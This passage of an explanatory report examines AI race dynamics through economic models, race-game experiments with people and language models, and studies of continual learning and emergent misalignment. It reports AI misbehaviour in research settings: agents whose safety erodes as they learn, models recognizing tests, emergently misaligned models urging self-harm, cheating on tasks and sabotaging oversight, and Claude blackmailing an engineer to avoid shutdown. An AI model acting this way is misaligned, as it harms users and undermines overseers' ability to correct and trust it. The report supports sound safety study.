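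A simpler model than theirs shows why. Each of *n* equal firms spends a fraction *v* of its resources on speed and values only its own safe success. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed, and the winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − *v*. Spending slightly more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of (*n* − 1)/(*nv*) and lowers the chance that a win is safe at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − *v*). The two rates are equal at *v* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). Two firms therefore each spend 33% of their resources on speed, five spend 44% and ten spend 47%, and the risk of disaster equals the fraction spent.

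The risk in this contest stays below 50% however many firms join, whereas in the 2013 model it approaches 100%. The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, so a slightly faster rival is certain to win, while here extra speed only improves a firm's odds. Both assumptions are plausible, and the choice between them can affect the risk more than the number of firms does.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. Below it, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, and above it they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained in a university summary of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Extra computing power can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the threshold, because some of it goes to safety work, but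 it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. Limiting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risk can persist.

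Developers' caution also depends on who bears the damage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes a race between two developers in which a disaster costs each of them *D*, whoever causes it. Each developer faces that cost whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to deploy, so *D* cancels out of the decision and increasing it deters neither developer. Each also ignores the other's loss, although the total is 2*D*. Tan shows that caution would return if the developer that caused the disaster had to pay 2*D*, or if the developers shared the prize.

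By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy in which only the careless developer bears the risk, so caution at least protects the firm that exercises it. This assumption fits a company that leaks its clients' files better than it fits an AI that escapes human control.

### Restraint between two firms

In the 2013 model, each team makes only one decision. Real developers watch each other for years, and in 2026 several of their chief executives said they would slow down if their rivals did. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such firms could both slow down without government involvement or a merger.

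At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits occurs at rate *λ*. A firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns exp(*αA* − *βB*), so *α* measures how much its own progress raises its profits and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them.

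If *λ* is the same everywhere above the threshold, what the firms do depends on how it compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can happen. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of keeping to the threshold. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up if it keeps to the threshold while its rival catches up.

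With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *λ* is 0.7, both firms would earn more if both held back, but a firm that holds back alone can't make the other follow. Faster safety research makes holding back easier. If *g* rises to 0.9 and *λ* stays at 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Greater danger leads to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the two make different assumptions about whether a firm can influence its rival. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will press ahead regardless. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond when the other slows down, so the prospect of a shared disaster gives both a reason to cooperate.

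When firms can respond to each other, secrecy makes the race more dangerous, whereas in the 2013 model the danger rises when firms know a rival's skill. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time *L* before deployment, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With *g* at 0.5, four months of hidden work, as with Anthropic's Mythos, would produce a lead worth two months of full-speed progress. Real developers can change course many times, so their situation is closer to this model than to one where each firm chooses once without seeing its rival's choice. Owners of specialized learners might take longer to notice a rival's lead, because they know less about each other's fields.

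### How large the incentive to race could be

The models described so far use arbitrary units, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same kind of race in months and percentages. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on improving their models. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, so they are judgments rather than measurements.

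Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up month by month. A total of 0.12, for instance, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, here one half. The sensitivity *κ* measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month ahead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.

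For three labs the total is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, since later profits are worth less. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the chance to win the prize from the others. A rule that binds every lab to the same pace leaves only the 0.25, because the prize still goes to one of them and nobody gains a head start. Under that rule the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

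The contest for the prize appears to explain nearly all of the racing, partly because Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would use half their computing power for research, which required a large contest term. The contest's share also depends on the order in which causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe, but removing it second closes only 39%. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the corresponding figures are 69% and 20%. The prize is an important cause of racing under all these settings, but its exact share is uncertain.

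With two labs instead of three, research takes 11% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five labs, research reaches its limit of 95% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. In these calculations, a fixed amount of danger is split among the labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five.

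With a single lab, the expression above reduces to *r*, so a monopolist would behave exactly as the common rule requires. This result again depends on Gan counting only the labs' losses, not the public's. It also assumes that the monopolist can wait. If a common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, and a dominant American firm with a Chinese rival a year behind might be in much the same position.

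| Chance of disaster | One developer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, skills known | 0% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Highest score wins, skills unknown | 0% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Toy contest over fixed resources | 0% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| Gan's calibrated takeoff | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

In every row, the second developer adds more risk than the next three combined. If that pattern holds, going from one developer to two matters much more than going from five to forty. But the low figures in the first column are all for a developer that bears the entire loss included in the model. A lone developer that bore 30% of that loss, as in the earlier illustration, could be as dangerous as two or three racing developers.

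The common rule would achieve a monopolist's pace while leaving the labs separate, so Gan argues for treating agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, without claiming that an exemption would be harmless. American antitrust guidance already judges some joint ventures and standard-setting case by case. The rule has to bind every lab, because if one lab alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Safety audits like those in the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would help less than a limit on speed, because labs respond to better safety by racing faster. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

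Publishing every research finding immediately would also bring the labs to the coordinated pace in this model, since no lab could get ahead. Continual learning would weaken that remedy, because a lab could publish its methods and still keep what its system had learned from two years of customers' work.

### What separate niches would change

None of these economists models specialized learners, so the effect of such learners on safety effort has to be inferred from the equations. Splitting the economy into niches makes each prize smaller, but that alone does not make teams more careful. Each team in the 2013 model compares winning with losing, so its choice depends on how much losers keep relative to the winner and stays the same if every payoff falls by half.

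The nearest case that anyone has modeled is in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which adds to the 2013 model a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. If the developers value the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half of those profits halves their effective enmity. For two teams with skills between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, that lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. A firm that loses the general race but keeps a litigation business worth half as much as the winner's position would have the same incentives. Five firms with such a fallback would run a risk of 67%, the same as two firms without one.

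This helps only if the niche remains valuable. If the winner's system can learn any trade, as Patel argued, the loser's litigation business may soon be worth little. And if several firms want the same niche and the first to occupy it will hold it for years, they are in a winner-take-all race for that niche. How dangerous that race is depends on how much damage a carelessly built litigation system could do.

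In Gan's model, niches would lower *π*, the prize's share of the industry's value. Cutting *π* from one half to one quarter reduces research from 50% to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Learning from deployment would instead raise *κ*, since a lab that releases early gains experience its rivals lack. Doubling *κ* raises research to its 95% limit and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. For a given number of labs, the incentive to race depends on the product of *π* and *κ*, so if niches halved *π* while learning from deployment doubled *κ*, the labs would race as hard as before.

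The same numbers can be used to estimate how much caution before a release might hurt a lab's competitive position. If a lab waits four months and a rival does not, the lab's odds against that rival fall by about 26% at Gan's value of *κ*, and would fall by about 45% if *κ* were twice as large. The rise in *κ* would be small if returns to experience diminish, as Patel argued in December 2025, and larger if they accelerate, as he predicted in August 2026.

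Niches have a less obvious disadvantage in the two-firm model of restraint. Firms in separate markets hardly reduce each other's profits, so *β* is low. In the earlier example, lowering *β* from 1 to 0.2 raises the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, so restraint is no longer possible at a hazard of 0.7. Both firms then move fast because it earns them more, rather than out of fear of each other, and the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. The example also assumes that danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead, which is harder to interpret when one firm builds litigation systems and the other designs chips.

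The effect of a dominant learner on safety depends mostly on timing. In the 2013 model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity chooses full safety even with rivals behind it, and compounding experience could eventually produce such a lead. Before then, several firms of similar skill would be competing for a winner-take-all position. Leads would be small and enmity high, which gives the worst results in the model, and the eventual winner would begin its dominance with a system built under those conditions. The model ends when one firm wins, so it leaves open whether that firm would later do the safety work it had skipped.

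## Race experiments with people and language models

The economists' models assume that developers work out and make their best choice, an assumption that experiments can test. Two experiments published in 2026 used the same race game, the first with human volunteers and the second with language models.

### The rules, and three rounds of play

Two players each run a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then see what the other chose. A Safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount:

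| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasts nine. The company with the most steps then wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are tied. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set in advance. The loser faces no risk of a setback. If the companies tie, each faces a separate risk based on its own choices.

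Suppose the maximum is 60%. In round 1, company A chooses Safe and company B chooses Unsafe, so A earns 0.6, B earns 2.4, and B leads by 1.5 steps to 1. In round 2, both choose Unsafe and earn 2 each, and B leads by 3 to 2.5. In round 3, both choose Safe and earn 1 each, and B leads by 4 to 3.5. If the race ended here, B would have 105.4 including the prize, and A would have 3.6. Because B chose Unsafe in two of the three rounds, it would have a 40% chance of losing everything, so its expected earnings would be about 63. A would keep its 3.6 for certain. If A had chosen Unsafe in round 3, the two would have tied, and A's expected earnings would have been 33.

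Over a nine-round race, a company that never changes its choice can expect to earn:

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both companies do much better if both stay Safe. But a rival that chooses Unsafe just once beats a company that is always Safe by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, the rival's risk over nine rounds is only 10%, and its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59.

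### How people played

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs for a prize worth £2, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% would make people more careful, but it made no measurable difference. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

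It is less clear whether people took more risks at 10%. The researchers added that condition after the first results surprised them, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level. The difference in risk-taking was barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the fact that paired players influence each other.

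A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. However, some pairs may have contained two bold players, which would look like imitation. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's baseline level of risk-taking, the link weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The effect in the paper's title has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another, and the researchers had not planned this test before collecting the data. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is only weak evidence for the prediction that danger comes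 from the team close behind.

Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, or how a third company would have changed the results. The unsafe option also earned more in each round, so some people might have chosen it without a race.

### How language models played

In August 2026, researchers reported results from the same game with seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. The human average over the same rounds was 56%.

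Most of the models also responded differently to risk:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Opus 5 reacted most sharply, almost always choosing Unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. Sonnet 5 was closest to people in how much its choices depended on the rival's last move.

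People also varied much more than copies of one model did. Some participants chose Safe in nearly every round and others in almost none, whereas most models stayed within a narrow range at each risk level. If competing companies took strategic advice from the same model, they might all be cautious or all be reckless.

Instructions had a larger effect than anything in the game itself. The researchers told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, using a six-level scale. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An owner could therefore make such a system reckless without any pressure from a rival, and the owner of a dominant learner could cause that recklessness across the whole economy.

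The models' understanding of the race is doubtful. The researchers tested comprehension on a different model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. Larger models would probably do better, but without such a test their choices can't be read as considered strategy.

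### More than two companies

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. These 180 races are the most direct test so far of whether more rivals make players in this game less safe.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two (separate runs) | 14.0% | 54.7% |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
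| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined the race. GPT-5.4-nano's recklessness jumped sharply between two companies and three, but adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the number of rivals may not have caused the jump.

This does not contradict the mathematical models, in which going from three developers to five raises the chance of disaster by only 4 to 13 percentage points. An experiment with 30 races for each model and group size could easily miss a change that small. No version of the game had only one developer, so the larger step from one to two remains untested.

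Position in the race affected GPT-5-nano's choices but hardly affected the other model's. When given no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With the bolder descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. One likely reason is that Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the leaders were often the companies that had already been taking risks.

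Older experiments with people varied the number of opponents more cleanly. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave students 100 units in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any amount on a lottery. Each bet had a four-in-five chance of losing and otherwise returned four times the amount bet. Whoever finished the round with the most units won cash. Betting nothing was always the best strategy, because a student who bet less than everyone else would win unless one of the others won the lottery. Students bet 17.8 units on average with one opponent and 36.7 with three. When they could also see each winner's total, the average in groups of four rose to about 50.

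The students were making a mistake that a company with analysts might avoid. But the experiment isolates a tendency to be bolder when a contest is more crowded, even when boldness doesn't help. It also suggests that openness doesn't always calm a race, since seeing what winners had achieved made the students bolder. Perhaps this is because a lucky winner's large total is more memorable than many small losses.

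Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared groups of two and eight in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* and found that more rivals do not increase risk-taking in every kind of contest. Participants chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box added a chip, except one that destroyed all their chips and cost them a penalty. In one version, the person with the most chips won the prize. In the other, each chip worked like a lottery ticket, so having more chips only improved the odds of winning.

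In Spadoni and Potters's experiment, when lottery tickets decided the prize, people opened 36.3 boxes on average in pairs and 34.8 in groups of eight. When the top score won the prize, they opened 37.7 in pairs and 51.0 in groups of eight. The experiment had only six groups of eight in each version, but the difference in the top-score version was large enough to be clear. Mathematical models of AI races also come in these two versions. Theory predicts that extra rivals increase risk-taking in both, but people took clearly more risk only when the top score won.

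Any single experiment of this kind is weak evidence about competition in general. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran all the designs on 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But the true effect varied between designs by about twice that average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs in ten.

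### Harm to outsiders, reputation and separate niches

In the race game, an Unsafe choice can ruin only the company that made it, and only if that company wins or ties. When the maximum risk is 90% and the rival keeps choosing Unsafe, a company therefore does best to stay half a step behind, collect its small payments and let the rival face the setback. Staying behind would not protect the company from a catastrophe that hit everyone, as in Gan's model, where labs share the danger.

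If Unsafe choices harmed outsiders, the number of companies would also matter, even if each one behaved the same. At the rates in the August experiment, three companies run by GPT-5.4-nano make about 2.5 Unsafe choices per round and five make 4.2, but the game counts only the winner's Unsafe choices.

Competition for customers can harm outsiders even without a race to finish first. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A specialized learner that improves by winning work could become more deceptive in the same way, and so could a dominant learner if its owner trained it to raise sales, because that training rewards persuasion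 whether or not another seller exists.

Reputation gives companies a reason to invest in safety that the players in these experiments lack. The players are anonymous and have no customers, whereas a company whose AI keeps inventing facts will lose business to a more accurate competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that safety and product quality are hard to separate, so intense competition should increase spending on preventing many types of accident. It also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which customers can't observe when they choose a product. Having several suppliers may therefore improve everyday reliability but do little to prevent the worst outcomes.

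The game also has no regulator, and the players cannot talk or sign an agreement. If people copy a rival's last move, a rule that made one company careful could make others more careful too, but nobody has tested this in the race game. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, with two minutes for each decision. A company has lawyers, safety staff and a board who can object, as well as investors who may push the other way, and the experiments don't show which would prevail.

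Giving each company a separate niche would change the game most, because the loser of this race gets almost nothing. Suppose each company had its own market worth 50, regardless of who was ahead, and always bore the risk from its own Unsafe choices. With a maximum risk of 60%, a company that stayed Safe for nine rounds against a Safe rival would earn 59. Choosing Unsafe in one round would raise that to 60.4 but add a 6.7% chance of losing everything, so its expected earnings would fall to 56.4. Staying Safe would be the better choice whatever the rival did. With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe would still be the better choice, because the risk to the company itself would be too small to outweigh the extra earnings.

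Nobody has run that version, but it fits the clearest result with human players, which is that extra rivals increase risk-taking mainly when the top performer takes the whole prize. The prize is also an important cause of racing in Gan's model. Dividing the economy into niches would therefore help most if each firm kept its own market and did not have to race others for it.

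## Experiments on models that keep learning, and the work of checking them

The language models that played the race game kept the same weights throughout. A continually learning system's weights change during use, so its safety test results can go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers check that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives little help with exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default. If the developer freezes the weights, those results hold until the next version. But if the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, then after six months CodeBot is a different system from the one that passed the tests.

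CodeBot can become less safe through ordinary use, even if nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so a model that learns to satisfy them also learns to give in. It may even learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Its safety training is not protected from these changes, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

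If the model learns from the tests, testing more often may also teach it to pass them without becoming safer. Inspectors can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, although the copy might still recognize the test.

### What happens to safety as systems learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let two versions of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model train themselves for 200 steps. Each model generated coding problems, tried to solve them and updated its weights based on the results. Every ten steps, the researchers gave it a standard set of harmful requests and counted the safe responses. The share of safe responses fell gradually during training, although the generated problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

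Safety can also decline when a system's weights stay fixed and it only keeps notes. In the same study, a coding agent built on a much larger Qwen model summarized what it had learned from three rounds of software tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4% with them. A customer service agent's behavior was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The researchers identified the cause from their logs, but they used only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the collapse is uncertain.

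Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested note-keeping more widely, with seven models doing harmless web and household tasks. In every case, the notes made the agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. GPT-4o's success rate on 100 harmful browser requests rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%. Because longer prompts can confuse a model, the researchers also ran a control that replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates returned to about where they had started. The increase therefore seems to come from the content of the notes, probably because they describe how to do a task and rarely when to refuse one.

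In the household tests, harmful behavior rose sharply over the first few dozen tasks and then leveled off without coming back down. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps with one Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from about 52% to just over 55%, which doesn't show that safety keeps falling indefinitely.

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler failures in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The assistant first did five ordinary tasks and could rewrite its own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. One assistant, for example, built a tool that hid private details only if someone asked it to. The researchers then switched off the assistant's learning and gave it five tasks that it could complete either safely or unsafely. They tested Kimi K2.5, Grok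 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

The learning assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical assistants that had not learned. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the others failed none. That gap exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for task sequences in which the learning assistant failed and the non-learning one did not. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and non-learners 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, but it still uses tasks written to provoke trouble, so neither set of results predicts how often the assistants would fail in ordinary use.

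Only Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments changed the models' weights. Most of those models were small, but a Llama model ten times as large as the two Qwen models also became less safe after training on tasks it had generated. The rest of the evidence is about notes and tools, which an owner can read and delete. Removing a bad lesson from the weights is much harder, and nobody can yet do it reliably.

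### Safeguards and their costs

When a model loses its safety training while learning something else, researchers can try the remedies they already use for other forgotten skills. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests. After they then trained it on 5,000 harmless math problems, 66.0% of harmful requests succeeded. With a method called dark experience replay, 0.5% succeeded, and this method gave the best balance of safety and usefulness.

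The method stores a few hundred safety examples along with the numerical outputs the model gave before the new training. During that training, it minimizes

error on the new task + *λ* × (current outputs − stored outputs)²,

where *λ* sets the importance of staying close to the old behavior. Take the toy model with a single weight *w*, which should now triple its input but has stored the answer from when it doubled. For an input of 1, the total is (*w* − 3)² + *λ*(*w* − 2)², which is smallest when *w* = (3 + 2*λ*)/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* at 1, *w* ends at 2.5, which is wrong for both jobs. A model with billions of weights has far more room to satisfy both terms. In the experiment, the share of math problems solved fell only from 24.8% to 22%.

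Another drawback of replay, which customers might notice more, is that the model refuses harmless prompts more often. When the researchers made a tenth of the training data harmful, replay cut the success rate of harmful requests from 76.7% to 2.3%, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked suspicious from 1.3% to 14.4%. With a different method, the model refused only 3.0% of those harmless prompts and was about as safe. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, more than half of harmful requests succeeded with that method. A company that wants to avoid frustrating its customers has a reason to choose the second method, even though it is more fragile.

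The replay experiments covered one round of training, whereas a continual learner goes through many. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained models on four tasks in a row, from general instructions to medical questions. Their method skips the examples that would change the weights most. Averaged over the four stages, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% for one Qwen model and from 44.2% to 18.3% for a Llama model. It needed 51% more computation, and the results were still worse than before any of this training.

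In work on systems that learn through notes, Shao and colleagues reminded their coding agent to treat past experience as a reference rather than a rule, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding examples of refusals worked better for Zhao and colleagues, but their agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Das and colleagues used separate software to read an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acted. This monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was in a tool, because the assistant's reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked data.

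All of these safeguards help, but most of them cost computing, speed or sales, so competitive pressure could discourage their use.

### Whether a narrow job keeps a system narrow

Specialized learners may be harder to check than they look, because learning one job can change a system's behavior in others. Testing a litigation system mainly on litigation could miss those changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told some users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

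Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is worrying because customers are less likely to notice and correct them. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of supplying examples of them, which is closer to how a system would learn from feedback on the job.

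The researchers suggest that adopting the character of someone who gives bad advice is easier for a model than learning to give bad advice only about cars. They found a pattern of activity in the models that is associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

The effect appears in models from more than one company. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause it and tested them only on questions outside the subject of their training. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change. The researchers also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so an inspector who relies on one score could miss the behavior that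 matters most.

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, in concentrations that a commercial specialist would seldom be trained on. When OpenAI's researchers used a real coding task in which models had learned to cheat, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious. But good data may not be fully safe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum and found some broad misalignment even with the answers readers had rated highest, though less than with the lowest-rated ones. In most of their tests on bad data, misalignment grew as the model learned the narrow material better.

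*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that narrow training can produce misalignment, but its results depended heavily on minor features of the data, such as the length of the answers. This makes it hard to predict when a specialist AI in use would become misaligned. There is still reason to test a specialist outside its own subject, because a litigation system that learns to mislead judges might also learn to mislead its owner.

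### How far good training carries over

Good behavior can spread between subjects too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

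A dataset less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice, worked better still. Three million tokens of it reduced misbehavior to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

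A regulator that publishes its tests could therefore make matters worse, because developers would train on similar cases and the scores would improve more than the systems themselves.

Another experiment reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived a further stage of training by reward. However, that stage rewarded harmless behavior, so the result is weak evidence about what would survive a year of learning from paying customers. The tests also covered only a few kinds of misconduct.

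The order of training also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then gave them all identical training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. If this holds for specialists, a base model's early training could affect what dozens of specialists built on it learn from their own work. The base model's developer could therefore improve or harm all of them, depending on how carefully it handled that early training.

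### An oversight budget

These findings help estimate how much oversight each industry structure would need. Suppose inspectors review one dominant learner every month and other systems every quarter, within the range Patel proposed. That makes 12 reviews a year for the dominant learner, 160 for 40 specialized learners, and 8,000 for one firm with 2,000 customer forks.

The reviews would not all take the same amount of work. Assume that every system needs 20 person-days of general testing for deception, sabotage and the like, because a narrow job does not guarantee narrow behavior. Testing each domain takes another ten. A specialist or a customer fork works in one domain and the dominant learner in 40. These figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter:

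| Arrangement | Reviews a year | Person-days per review | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant learner, monthly | 12 | 420 | 5,040 |
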